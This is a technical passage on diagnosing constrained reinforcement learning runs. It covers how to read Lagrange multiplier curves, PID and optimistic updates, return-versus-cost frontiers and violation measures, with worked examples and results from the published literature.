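A multiplier that levels off at a positive value, with cost staying near the limit, usually means the constraint is binding. The two observations count as one piece of evidence, because a multiplier that is flat at a positive value implies an average cost at the limit.

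The same pattern can appear when the cost of the best unconstrained policy happens to equal the limit. It can also appear when the constraint uses the wrong cost or the wrong statistic, because the multiplier's updates depend only on the number supplied to them.

If the multiplier is flat but cost is well away from the limit, the plain update can't be working normally. When cost is above the limit, the likely causes are a cap or a tiny step size. When cost is below it, the cause is a tiny step size or a different update rule.

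### Falling to zero, and two false readings

When the multiplier reaches zero and stays there, the policy is training on reward alone. If return then levels off and cost is still below the limit, the constraint is probably slack. The same pattern is much weaker evidence early in training. An untrained robot that barely moves hits few obstacles, so its multiplier can stay at zero until the robot becomes competent enough to do harm. The multiplier is also zero when the cost function misses most of the harm.

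Slack constraints are harder to recognize when their multiplier is positive, which can happen after an early violation. Suppose early violations raise the multiplier to 5, and the policy then improves until its cost is 20 against a limit of 25. With a step size of 0.035, each update lowers the multiplier by $0.035 \times 5 = 0.175$, so it takes 29 updates to reach zero. At 20,000 steps per update, the multiplier stays positive for 580,000 steps only because of the earlier violations.

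The multiplier may have climbed much faster. At a cost of 50, it gains 0.875 per update and reaches 5 in six updates. Cost can't go below zero, so the margin can't exceed the limit, but a violation can be many times the limit. This matters most when the limit is a small rate. If at most 10% of answers may be harmful, the margin is never more than 0.1, and at the same step size a multiplier of 5 takes at least 1,429 updates to fall to zero, while Han's vision-language runs lasted 80 updates.

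How the multiplier's decline ends is more informative than the decline itself. If the constraint is slack, the multiplier falls to zero and cost stays below the limit. If it is binding, cost rises back to the limit as the penalty weakens, and the multiplier either stops falling before it reaches zero or soon starts climbing again.

Noise can also keep the multiplier positive. Suppose the true average cost is 20, the limit is 25, and the measured average varies around 20 with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10. A high measurement raises the multiplier. A low one lowers it only as far as zero, and the floor discards the rest. To estimate the resulting average $\bar\lambda$, consider what changes the average of $\lambda^2$. Noise adds about $\eta^2\sigma^2$ per update, and the downward drift removes $2\eta m\bar\lambda$, where $m$ is the margin. In a steady state these are equal, so

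$$\bar\lambda \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2m} = \frac{0.035 \times 100}{2 \times 5} = 0.35.$$

The approximation is most accurate when the noise is much larger than the margin. Here the noise is only twice the margin, and an exact calculation with independent, normally distributed noise gives 0.19, with the multiplier at exactly zero in about half of all updates. Correlated noise raises this value. OmniSafe's 50-episode average introduces correlation by reusing episodes from earlier epochs, and with 20 new episodes per epoch this multiplies the formula's value by 2.6, to about 0.9.

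All of these values are above 0.171, the optimal multiplier of the binding constraint in the two-action example. The size of the multiplier therefore can't separate a binding constraint from a slack one with noisy measurements. Other features can:

- **Average margin.** It is 5 in the noisy slack case, but close to zero for a binding constraint once training has settled.
- **Contact with zero.** A slack constraint's multiplier keeps returning to zero between spikes. A binding one usually stays away from it, unless the swings are large.
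- **Step size.** Halving $\eta$ halves the noise floor but leaves the optimal multiplier unchanged. Collecting twice as many independent episodes per update also halves the floor.

### Climbing without a stop

A multiplier that never stops rising means cost has stayed above the limit. The limit may be unreachable, or the policy may be learning slowly. In GRPO training, standardisation may also have cancelled the penalty. Distinguishing an unreachable limit from slow learning takes extra runs, which a later section covers.

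The multiplier may also still be far from its optimal value. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a simple simulated robot with its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Larger rewards increase the optimal multiplier but not the size of the update steps, so with the largest rewards the multiplier had not reached its full value by the end of the plotted run.

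Their remedy rescales the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so that reward and cost affect the update equally when the multiplier is 1. The learning curves for all three reward scales then nearly coincided. After rescaling, the weight on cost in the original units is the multiplier times the reward gradient's length divided by the cost gradient's length, so the log needs to include that ratio too.

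A limit can also be reachable but close to the lowest or highest average cost that any policy can achieve. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) gives an informal argument using the two extremes. Suppose every policy's average cost lies between 0 and a maximum $B$. If the limit is 0, the violation $J_C - 0$ is never negative, so the multiplier can never fall, and the penalty comes to dominate training. If the limit is $B$, the violation is never positive, so the multiplier can never rise, and reward dominates. Training doesn't alternate between the penalty and reward in either case.

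The two-action example shows how this changes as the limit moves inwards. The policy always takes the safe action (cost 5) or always takes the risky one (cost 40), depending on whether the multiplier is above or below 0.171.

| Limit | Change in multiplier when the policy takes the risk | Change when it plays safe | Share of updates spent on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $+35\eta$ | 0 | Only the initial climb |
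| 6 | $+34\eta$ | $-\eta$ | 3% |
| 25 | $+15\eta$ | $-20\eta$ | 57% |
| 39 | $+\eta$ | $-34\eta$ | 97% |

With a limit of 5, the multiplier rises to just above 0.171 and stays there. With a limit of 6, it makes rare sharp jumps, each followed by a long decline. It swings roughly evenly only when the limit is near the middle of the range, so lopsided swings suggest that the limit is close to one end.

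Moskovitz and colleagues found that earlier researchers had chosen extreme limits for the Real-World RL Suite, a widely used set of robot tasks, to avoid oscillations. Smooth multiplier curves in published results are therefore weaker evidence that a method is stable, because the multiplier may still oscillate at a less extreme limit.

### Swings and integral control

Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual multiplier update is an integral controller, the control engineering term for a controller that reacts to accumulated error. Here the error is the constraint violation. A badly tuned integral controller tends to oscillate because it responds late. The multiplier keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling. It peaks when cost returns to the limit, so it pushes cost well below the limit.

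If cost follows a sine wave around the limit, with amplitude $A$ and a period of $T$ updates, the multiplier follows a wave a quarter of a period later, with amplitude $\eta A T / 2\pi$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, a cost amplitude of 15 and a period of 100 updates, the multiplier swings 2.4 above and below its average. It peaks when cost falls through the limit and reaches its minimum when cost rises through it. Adam adds further lag, so the peak comes later.

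The two-action example shows where the cycle comes from. Suppose the policy changes gradually instead of jumping to its best response. With a step size of $\kappa$ for the policy, the risky share $p$ and the multiplier change at the rates

$$\dot p = \kappa\,(6 - 35\lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta\,(35p - 20).$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\ddot p = -1225\,\kappa\eta\,(p - 0.571).$$

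This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so $p$ swings around 0.571 indefinitely. A larger $\eta$ acts like a stiffer spring and shortens the period. In more realistic problems, curvature in the reward and cost functions can damp the swings, but here both functions are linear in $p$, so there is no damping.

When average cost repeatedly swings above and below the limit, the constraint is usually binding. Cost would not keep dropping below an unreachable limit, and if the constraint were slack, cost would normally stay below the limit once the penalty had faded. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, unconstrained runs broke every limit by a wide margin and earned more reward, which confirms that the constraints were binding.

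Those experiments used Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. The plain update produced swings or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the tasks. On one Doggo task with a limit of 50, the team varied the step size over several orders of magnitude. Larger steps made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but also reduced the return.

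To find out why, the team looked at the multiplier on another Doggo task, with a limit of 200. At a step size of 0.1, the weight on cost, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. The paper attributes the lower return to these jumps. The cost curve from the same run looked excellent, and smoothing hid many of the multiplier's jumps. An engineer should therefore plot the raw multiplier next to any smoothed version.

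### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to make the multiplier respond sooner. With $\Delta = J_C - d$ as the current violation and $I$ as the accumulated one, which the code keeps at zero or above, their PID rule is

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\bigr).$$

The proportional term, $K_P\Delta$, reacts to the violation immediately. The derivative term, $K_D\,\partial$, reacts to increases in cost, and $\partial$ is zero when cost is falling. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the plain update, with $K_I$ as the step size.

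In the two-action example, the proportional term supplies the missing friction:

$$\ddot p = -1225\,\kappa K_P\,\dot p - 1225\,\kappa K_I\,(p - 0.571).$$

Experimental results support this. On the Doggo task with a limit of 50, setting $K_P$ to 0.25 or 1 reduced most swings to the level of the noise for any $K_I$ above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to a $K_I$ of about 0.1. Proportional control also reduced the total violation during training on all four tasks compared, except at the highest values of $K_I$. Derivative control removed the overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. When the team raised the limit from 10 to 35 partway through training in one test, cost rose to the new limit more gradually with the derivative term.

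The proportional and derivative terms smooth the cost curve but make the total multiplier harder to read. Suppose a binding constraint has an optimal multiplier of 0.171 and the integral term has settled at that value. With $K_P = 0.1$, a noisy batch with cost 10 above the limit gives a multiplier of 1.171. A batch with cost 10 below the limit gives $0.171 - 1$, which the rule raises to zero. The logged multiplier then jumps between zero and more than 1, although the integral term hasn't changed. The derivative term can also make the multiplier positive while cost is still below the limit, just because cost is rising.

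The integral term, $K_I I$, is the component to read. When training settles, the other two terms average roughly zero, and the integral term accounts for the whole penalty. It is best to log it separately. If only the total is logged, an engineer can recover the integral term by subtracting the other two, except in rows where the total is zero. The subtraction also has to reproduce any smoothing applied to those two terms. Stooke and colleagues smoothed both and measured the change in cost over 15 updates. Delayed decay and the noise floor still affect the integral term, with $K_I$ in place of $\eta$.

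### Averages and the last checkpoint

In the two-action example with exact best responses, the average cost over a run is 25, but each checkpoint has a cost of either 5 or 40. Someone who stops at a random update has a 57% chance of getting the policy that always takes the risk.

Each run needs its own curve, because averaging over several runs can hide oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The average over random seeds looked stable, but a single run alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which satisfied it but earned little reward. Swings in different runs peak at different times, so they largely cancel in the average. With eight runs at random points in the cycle, the swing in the average is typically about a third of its size in a single run.

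Whether the multiplier is rising or falling indicates which kind of policy a checkpoint holds. In a ball-catching game from the same paper, the agent could spend only a limited time on the left side of the screen. The agent caught the ball but lingered on the left when the multiplier was rising sharply, and ignored balls that fell on that side when the multiplier was falling.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that training again with the multiplier fixed at its average can fail to avoid the problem, because suboptimal policies can tie with the optimal one at the optimal multiplier, as in the two-action example.

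In one example, an agent moves between a central location and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outer location and otherwise as much as possible at the centre. Each multiplier acts as a reward for time spent at an outer location. If both are below 1, the agent does best to return to the centre whenever it can. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent does best to stay at that location permanently. At the optimum both equal 1, so every location gives the same reward and every policy is a best response. One optimal policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at each step, but the multipliers don't distinguish it from any other policy.

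They argue that such ties are common. When penalties are fixed, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but constrained problems often need a random one. In those cases, several policies must tie for best at the optimal multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a fixed multiplier on five simulated robot tasks, setting it to the average final value from earlier runs. The resulting agents scored worse than agents trained with the team's own method.

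Even within one run, the policy in a given row of a log may not yet have adapted to the multiplier in that row. In a 400,000-rollout run of the three-location task, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues saw a multiplier cross 1 at around rollout 382,000. The policy switched about 8,000 rollouts later because it had to relearn its behaviour, and the multiplier kept climbing in the meantime.

When the multiplier oscillates, an engineer can average it over several complete cycles, leaving out the initial climb, to estimate how much reward would be gained per unit of loosening a binding constraint. To get a policy with the average behaviour, the engineer can save checkpoints throughout a cycle and choose one at random for each episode. In the two-action example, this gives an average cost of 25. Averaging the network parameters is not a substitute, as it failed to converge even in a two-state test by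 Moskovitz and colleagues.

### Optimistic updates

ReLOAD, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, aims to make the final policy itself converge. It uses optimistic updates, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. For the multiplier, this means

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(2\Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1})\bigr).$$

Since $2\Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1} = \Delta_k + (\Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1})$, each optimistic update adds an extra difference, scaled by $\eta$. Over many updates, these extra terms sum to $\eta\Delta_k$ plus a constant. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, an optimistic update is the same as adding a proportional term with $K_P = \eta$. Subtracting $\eta$ times the latest violation removes this term from the curve before it is read.

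The paper proves that making only the multiplier update optimistic is not always enough. Its counterexample is a game in which one side chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. With plain updates, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ per step, and making one side optimistic doesn't stop the swings. ReLOAD therefore makes the policy update optimistic as well.

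This seems to conflict with the results of Stooke and colleagues, who damped only the multiplier. The size of the proportional term may explain the difference. In the $xy$ game with a step size of 0.1, a one-sided proportional term of 0.1 only roughly cancels the outward drift, while a term of 0.5 shrinks the swings by about 2% per step. Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1, usually with a much smaller $K_I$. ReLOAD still outscored their PID method on the five robot tasks, which Moskovitz and colleagues chose because standard agents oscillate on them.

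Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, apply the idea to language models. Their small test case has two possible answers. The answer with the higher reward may appear at most 30% of the time, and a separate penalty discourages departures from a reference policy that already uses it 30% of the time. The optimal multiplier is 1. The separate penalty gives every multiplier a single best response, so there are no ties. The plain update still oscillated at the step sizes tested, so ties are not the only cause of swings. The optimistic update converged.

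They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with deliberately large step sizes. The final policy met the safety constraint under the optimistic update, but safety deteriorated under the plain one. Their code updates the logarithm of the multiplier, so a slack constraint appears in the training log as a small positive value, as it does with softmax weights.

### Updates that change what the multiplier responds to

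Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a controller that estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. They also replace the fixed limit with a moving target, $r(t)$, which starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. If cost starts at 65 and is initially steady, the limit is 25 and the target's speed setting is 0.1 per update, then

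$$r(t) = 25 + 40\,(1 + 0.1t)\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

After 10 updates the target is 54.4. A cost of 50 is then 25 above the limit but 4.4 below the target, so it pushes the multiplier down. This downward push looks like a bug if the log doesn't record the target.

The new method reduced violations. On a task in which a simulated car pushes a box, PPO exceeded the limit during 68% of training with the plain update, 62% with PID and 42% with the new method. Average cost over training was 43.4, 33.7 and 29.2 respectively, against a limit of 25. In a separate test on a racing-car task, removing the moving target raised the share of training in violation from 33% to 65%, so the moving target accounted for much of the benefit on that task.

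Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the running total altogether. Their method, SDLA, computes a new multiplier from each batch of episodes. It uses the average cost $c$ and a second average, $m$, which gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the penalty. Between zero and its cap, the multiplier satisfies

$$\lambda = \beta\,(c + m - d),$$

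where $\beta$ sets how strongly it responds. If every episode costs 20, both averages are 20. With a limit of 25 and the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, even though the policy has a margin of 5. It stays at 1.5 for as long as the costs do.

The team compared complete training logs from SDLA and PPO-Lagrangian on two simulated robots, with a limit of 25.

| Measure over the whole run | Ant, PPO-Lagrangian | Ant, SDLA | Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian | Walker2d, SDLA |
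|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in multiplier per update | 0.0075 | 0.0865 | 0.0115 | 0.1154 |
| Updates with cost over the limit | 38.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 13.0% |
| Average overshoot, counting updates under the limit as zero | 3.25 | 0.18 | 4.90 | 1.41 |
| Updates at which cost crossed the limit | 5.2% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 4.0% |

SDLA's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, yet SDLA kept cost under the limit more consistently. A jumpy multiplier is therefore not in itself a sign of unstable training. The return on Ant was also almost the same, at 3,200 for SDLA and 3,206 for PPO-Lagrangian. Weakening the part of SDLA that restrains the multiplier made it jump about nine times as much as before, but the return fell by less than 4%.

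The constraint was strongly binding on the Ant task, where PPO without it earned a reward of 5,978 at a cost of 958. SDLA finished with an average cost of 19.7, about 5 below the limit. Under the plain update, a positive multiplier with a steady margin of that size would instead suggest a slack constraint with slow decay or noise.

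## Reading return against cost

A plot of return against cost can show how much return the policy would have achieved without the constraint, which a multiplier curve cannot. Cost goes on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, with a vertical line at the cost limit. Each finished run is one point, placed at its average cost and return over the last few percent of training. If the runs differ only in how heavily they penalise cost, the upper edge of the points approximates the frontier.

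### Why the path of one run is not the frontier

The same plot drawn from a single log, with one point per epoch, mostly shows how the policy learned. Suppose the two-action example gains a third action with reward 1 and cost 30. An untrained policy that picks all three actions equally often has a return of 5 at a cost of 25, which is 2.43 below the frontier. If it learns to drop the third action and splits evenly between the other two, its return rises to 7 and its cost falls to 22.5. Return therefore grows by 0.8 for every unit of cost removed along this path, whereas on the frontier it grows by 0.171 for every unit of cost added.

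The path does give a lower bound on the frontier. Training has produced every policy on the path, so apart from noise the frontier must pass through or above each point. *SHAPO* (2026), a method for safer exploration, plots return against cost rate during training on two navigation tasks and describes its improvement as an expanded frontier. Such a plot can show that one algorithm finds better combinations of return and cost than another, but its slope does not measure how much return would rise if the constraint were loosened slightly.

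### What the slope means

Tightening the limit slightly lowers return a lot where the frontier is steep but very little where it is almost flat, so a constraint there is nearly slack. The slope at the limit equals the optimal multiplier, and when there are several constraints, each has its own slope. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, has separate budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens. Under standard regularity conditions, its multiplier on tokens is the accuracy gained per extra token allowed. An engineer has to hold the other budgets fixed to measure one of these slopes.

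Paternain and colleagues showed that the frontier is concave, so its slope never increases as cost rises. Tightening a limit by ten units therefore lowers return by at least as much as loosening it by ten units would raise it.

Slopes depend on the units of reward and cost, so one way to compare tasks is to multiply the slope by the limit and divide by the return. In the two-action example, a limit of 25 gives $0.171 \times 25 / 7.43 = 0.58$, so tightening the limit by 1% lowers the return by about 0.58%. The ratio is meaningful only if a return of zero corresponds to something meaningful, such as no progress on the task.

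### Eight measured frontiers

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) contains the largest set of measured frontiers. It covers eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four of them (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), a simple robot navigates around hazards. In the other four (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a walking or running robot must stay under a speed limit.

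For each of the eight tasks, the team trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They also trained at two cost limits per task with three methods: the best fixed multiplier for that limit, the plain multiplier update, and a PID update. They ran every setting with ten seeds, for a total of $8 \times (25 + 6) \times 10 = 2{,}480$ runs of 35 million steps each. The experiments took about 57,000 CPU core-hours.

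The team highlights three shapes:

- **Steep, then flat.** On PointCircle1, return drops sharply at costs below about 20 and changes little above that. Most of the drop seems to come at very low costs, since a fixed multiplier earned 43.4 at a cost of 3.9 and PID earned only 46.1 at a cost of 23.4.
- **Nearly straight.** On PointButton1, each unit of cost is worth about the same return everywhere.
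- **Steep, flat, then steep again.** On Hopper, the constraint is very restrictive below a cost of about 25, less so between 25 and 300, and restrictive again above 300.

The Hopper curve conflicts with the theory because it gets steeper at higher cost, which a concave frontier can't do. The plain update earned 1,683 on Hopper at limits of both 25 and 400, and its cost at the limit of 400 was 358. The best fixed multiplier for the limit of 400 earned 1,980 at a cost of 429. Choosing at random, once per episode, between the plain update's policy for the limit of 25 and this fixed-multiplier policy would give about 1,927 at a cost of 358. That is 244 more than the plain update earned at the same cost, so the measured curve is probably too low in the middle. But the gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so the second steep stretch may be noise. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing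 across very different seeds caused small dips in return on Hopper and Push.

A straight frontier causes a different problem for this method. In the two-action example, three of the 25 fixed multipliers are below 0.171 and would produce the always-risky policy. The other 22 would produce the always-safe one, leaving no points in between. Real training is less exact, so some points land in the gap, and averaging over seeds adds more. If half the seeds end at each extreme, their average falls on the frontier at a cost that no single run had, so plotting each seed separately is safer.

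PointGoal1 shows how much the choice of limit can matter. The table gives averages and standard deviations across seeds.

| Method | Return, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 5.80 ± 2.77 | 8.49 ± 4.84 | 23.80 ± 0.92 | 25.48 ± 1.82 |
| Plain update | 6.62 ± 3.12 | 9.06 ± 2.46 | 22.83 ± 1.85 | 25.52 ± 0.56 |
| PID update | 22.34 ± 1.64 | 27.47 ± 2.13 | 24.73 ± 0.70 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |

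Under the plain update, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 removed 71% of the return, an average slope of 0.98 per unit of cost. The slope is only about 0.36 between the plain update's result at limit 25 and PID's result at a cost of 30.8, so the frontier seems to bend near 25.

PID has easily the highest return at a cost limit of 10, but its cost is almost three times that limit, which puts its point further to the right on the plot. The excess cost may come from its integral gain of 0.0001, at which a violation of 17 raises the multiplier by only 0.0017 per update.

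The sweep did not include a multiplier of zero, so it doesn't directly show that these limits are binding. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that SAC, another standard algorithm, reached a cost of 49.15 on PointGoal1 without a constraint. Limits of 10 and 25 are far below that, so neither is likely to be slack.

Spoor and colleagues ranked methods by return, counting only those whose average cost met the limit. The plain update won 7 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID won 6 and the fixed multiplier won 2. In the remaining combination, PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit, two of them by only about 0.5. The plain update won most often at the tighter limits, on five of the eight tasks, and PID won most often at the looser ones, on four. Walker2d was the only task with the same winner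 at both limits. Comparing two algorithms at a single limit is therefore weak evidence of which is better in general.

The averages also hide large differences between seeds. On HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Since cost can't be negative, some runs must have exceeded the limit even though the average met it. On Ant at a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier's average return was −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while the other two methods earned more than 3,300.

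A measured frontier also depends on the training algorithm. In a smaller test on PointCircle1, with 15 multipliers and five seeds, SAC's curve had a different shape from PPO's and showed a worse trade-off.

### Three runs instead of 2,480

To judge one constraint, an engineer needs only a small part of the frontier. Three kinds of run are usually enough:

1. An unconstrained run, with the multiplier held at zero and everything else unchanged.
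2. The run in question.
3. A run with the limit moved slightly.

With ten seeds each, that is 30 runs, or about 690 core-hours at the 23 per run that Spoor and colleagues needed.

If the unconstrained run meets the limit, the constraint was slack. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, applied this test with ordinary PPO. The limit was 25 on every task, and each task has three difficulty levels.

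| Task and level | PPO return | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost | Verdict from the PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Velocity, 1 | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12.0 | Binding |
| Humanoid Height, 1 | 5,230 | 20.2 | 2,793 | 6.4 | Slack |
| Walker Pathway, 2 | 10,434 | 21.8 | 6,823 | 20.0 | Slack, narrowly |
| Walker Pathway, 3 | 11,025 | 36.7 | 2,076 | 14.8 | Binding |

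All four constrained runs finished well under the limit, by 13.0, 18.6, 5.0 and 10.2. The smallest and largest margins both belong to slack constraints, so the margin alone would not have separated the two verdicts. On Walker Pathway, 95% confidence intervals are still around 30% of the average with ten seeds, so an unconstrained cost of 21.8 is only weak evidence that the constraint is slack.

The judgment also depends on how well the unconstrained run learned the task. On Humanoid Height, unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit, although PPO had stayed within it. If SAC's policy has a higher return than PPO's, the constraint is binding, and PPO stayed within the limit only because it failed to find the better policy. A run that learned nothing may meet any limit through inactivity, so an unconstrained run's cost counts as evidence only if its return is reasonably high.

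The condition "everything else unchanged" is important. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiplier that adjusts a trained policy while it is in use. On a task with a four-legged robot, this method had an average cost of 4.08, compared with 5.55 for an older method without a multiplier. But with the multiplier held at zero, the same trained network had a cost of 3.54. The multiplier had therefore raised the cost, and the improvement over the older method came from some other difference between the two trained networks.

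If the unconstrained run exceeds the limit and earns a higher return, the third run shows how much return increases per unit of extra cost allowed. In the two-action example, raising the limit from 25 to 27 should add 0.34 to the return, twice the multiplier of 0.171. Real runs rarely finish exactly at their limits, so it is better to divide the change in return by the measured change in cost than by the change in the limit.

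The test fails if cost does not follow the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained a simulated racing car with limits of 15, 25 and 35, with only one run each at 15 and 35. Return was 63.8, 63.8 and 63.9, and cost was 42.5, 40.7 and 46.5. Cost exceeded even the loosest limit in all three cases, so the flat return does not show that the constraint was slack. The three results are roughly the same point on the curve of return against cost, so they cannot be used to estimate its slope.

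The return in that experiment may not measure driving. At each of 1,000 steps, the car received a bonus of 0.1 times a score between 0 and 1, based on how well the camera image matched descriptions of desirable driving. The bonus can total as much as 100 per episode, while the return from PPO without it was only 1.3. If most of the 63.8 return is bonus and the bonus barely depends on what the car does, return would stay flat as the limit changes.

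### When the slope and the multiplier disagree

Suppose the limit moves by 2, the logged multiplier predicts a gain of 0.34 and the return does something else. Rescaled gradients are the easiest explanation to check. Spoor and colleagues used the rescaling of Stooke and colleagues, which multiplies the cost gradient by $\beta = \|g_R\| / \|g_C\|$. Training then settles when

$$g_R = \lambda\beta\, g_C,$$

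so the price is $\lambda\beta$ instead of $\lambda$. On PointGoal1, the best fixed multiplier was 4.67 at a limit of 10 and 2.31 at a limit of 25. If these were slopes of a concave frontier, the average slope between the limits would have to lie between them, but it was about 1.

With exact gradients, this rescaling would make the multiplier independent of the frontier's slope. Taking lengths on both sides of the equation gives $\|g_R\| = \lambda\|g_R\|$, so the multiplier could settle only at 1. Sampling noise adds to the lengths of estimated gradients, which probably explains why the best fixed multipliers on the navigation tasks still ranged from 0.73 to 7.95. Discounting can cause a smaller mismatch, since the plot usually shows undiscounted sums.

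Unfinished training is another explanation. If the multiplier in the two-action example has overshot to 0.3, the policy always takes the safe action and its return is 4. Raising the limit to 27 changes nothing at first, although the multiplier implies a gain of 0.6.

A drop in return after loosening the limit is a clearer warning. Every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one, so the best attainable return can't fall. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for robot hands, includes a test of four limits on actuator power, from 4.32 to 144. With the algorithm CPO, the two tighter limits gave lower reward and less accurate playing than the two looser ones, as expected. With another algorithm, CUP, the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing. That result must come from noise or incomplete learning. Longer runs, with more than the three seeds used per limit, can show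 which.

A change in the limit has to be large enough for its effect on return to be detectable above the noise between seeds. On PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, return under the plain update had a standard deviation of 1.85 across seeds. At a slope of 0.36, raising the limit by 2 should add about 0.7 to return. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take around 50 seeds at each limit. Raising the limit by 10 would take only two or three seeds at each limit if the slope stayed the same, but the measured slope would then be an average over a long stretch of the frontier.

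With so few seeds, the measured spread is unreliable. Tomilin and colleagues found that on two of their eight tasks the confidence interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Averaged over all eight tasks, the interval shrank from about 40% of the mean at three seeds to 22% at five, with little improvement after that.

Finally, the frontier may curve or have a kink near the limit, like the one at a cost of 40 in the two-action example. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found that tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it.

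Moving the limit in both directions shows whether this is the cause. On a concave frontier, the multiplier, once converted to the right units, should lie between the slopes measured above and below the limit. If it does, there is no mismatch to explain.

### Constraints that matter only early in training

A penalty can change a policy early in training and then disappear from the log. Suppose the limit in the two-action example is 25, and early violations drive the multiplier so high that the policy learns to take the risk with a probability of only 0.001. Cost falls to about 5 and the multiplier gradually returns to zero. The log then shows a margin of 20, no penalty and a flat return of 4, as it would for a slack constraint, even though this constraint is binding.

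Without the penalty, reward favours the risky action again, but the policy almost never tries it. If the network produces $p$ by passing a single number through a sigmoid, ordinary gradient training with step size $\kappa$ changes it at the rate

$$\dot p = 6\kappa\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

At this rate, getting from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 76 times as long as getting from 0.1 to 0.5. The return can look level for the rest of the run because learning has become slow.

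Training an unconstrained run from the original starting weights is a much stronger test of whether the constraint is binding than setting the multiplier to zero in the finished run and continuing to train. The unconstrained run never learns to avoid the risky action, so it ends with a return of 10 at a cost of 40, which shows that the constraint is binding. The continued run starts from a policy that already avoids the risky action, and it may keep avoiding it for a long time after the multiplier is set to zero.

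The unconstrained run can also meet the limit and still earn much more than the constrained one. The constraint is then slack, but its penalty may have damaged learning, as probably happened with Tessler and colleagues' walker. Humanoid Height at level 1 looks similar, because PPO-Lagrangian earned about half as much as PPO under a limit that PPO met anyway. The gap is odd, though, because PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at zero and its average cost per episode never exceeded the limit during training. If the multiplier stayed at zero, PPO-Lagrangian was equivalent to ordinary PPO and should have earned about as much.

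The units of the multiplier update may explain the difference. The update in *CRAX* compares cost per step with the limit divided by the full episode length, here $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$. Suppose the robot falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 6, which is far below 25 but averages 0.03 per step, above the 0.025 threshold. If the code averages over the steps taken, the multiplier rises. The penalty would then be strongest early in training, when the robot falls most often, and a plot of cost per episode would show no violation. The logged multiplier would show whether this happened.

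Another check is to train without the constraint first and add it later. Tomilin and colleagues did this on the hardest level of several tasks, training PPO without a constraint for half the steps and then continuing from its weights with a constrained algorithm. On Walker Pathway, the resulting policies made better use of the allowed cost than policies trained with the constraint from the start, which were too cautious. The limit was the same in both cases, so at least part of the lost return came from the order of training. The approach did not help on Point Goal. On Reacher Reach, where a robot arm has to avoid hazards, all but one of the constrained algorithms ended above the limit.

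## Reading violation rates

A claim that one training run had fewer violations than another can mean that it had a lower average cost at the end of training, a lower total cost over all of training, fewer episodes above the limit, or less severe worst episodes. A run can be better on one of these measures and worse on another, and they support different verdicts about the constraint.

Suppose that at the end of training, 90% of episodes have a cost of 10 and 10% have a cost of 150. The mean cost is 24, which meets a limit of 25, but 10% of episodes reach six times the limit. Suppose also that training lasted 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and that the mean cost per episode was 60 over the first 2,000 episodes and 24 after that.

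| Number | Value in the example | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
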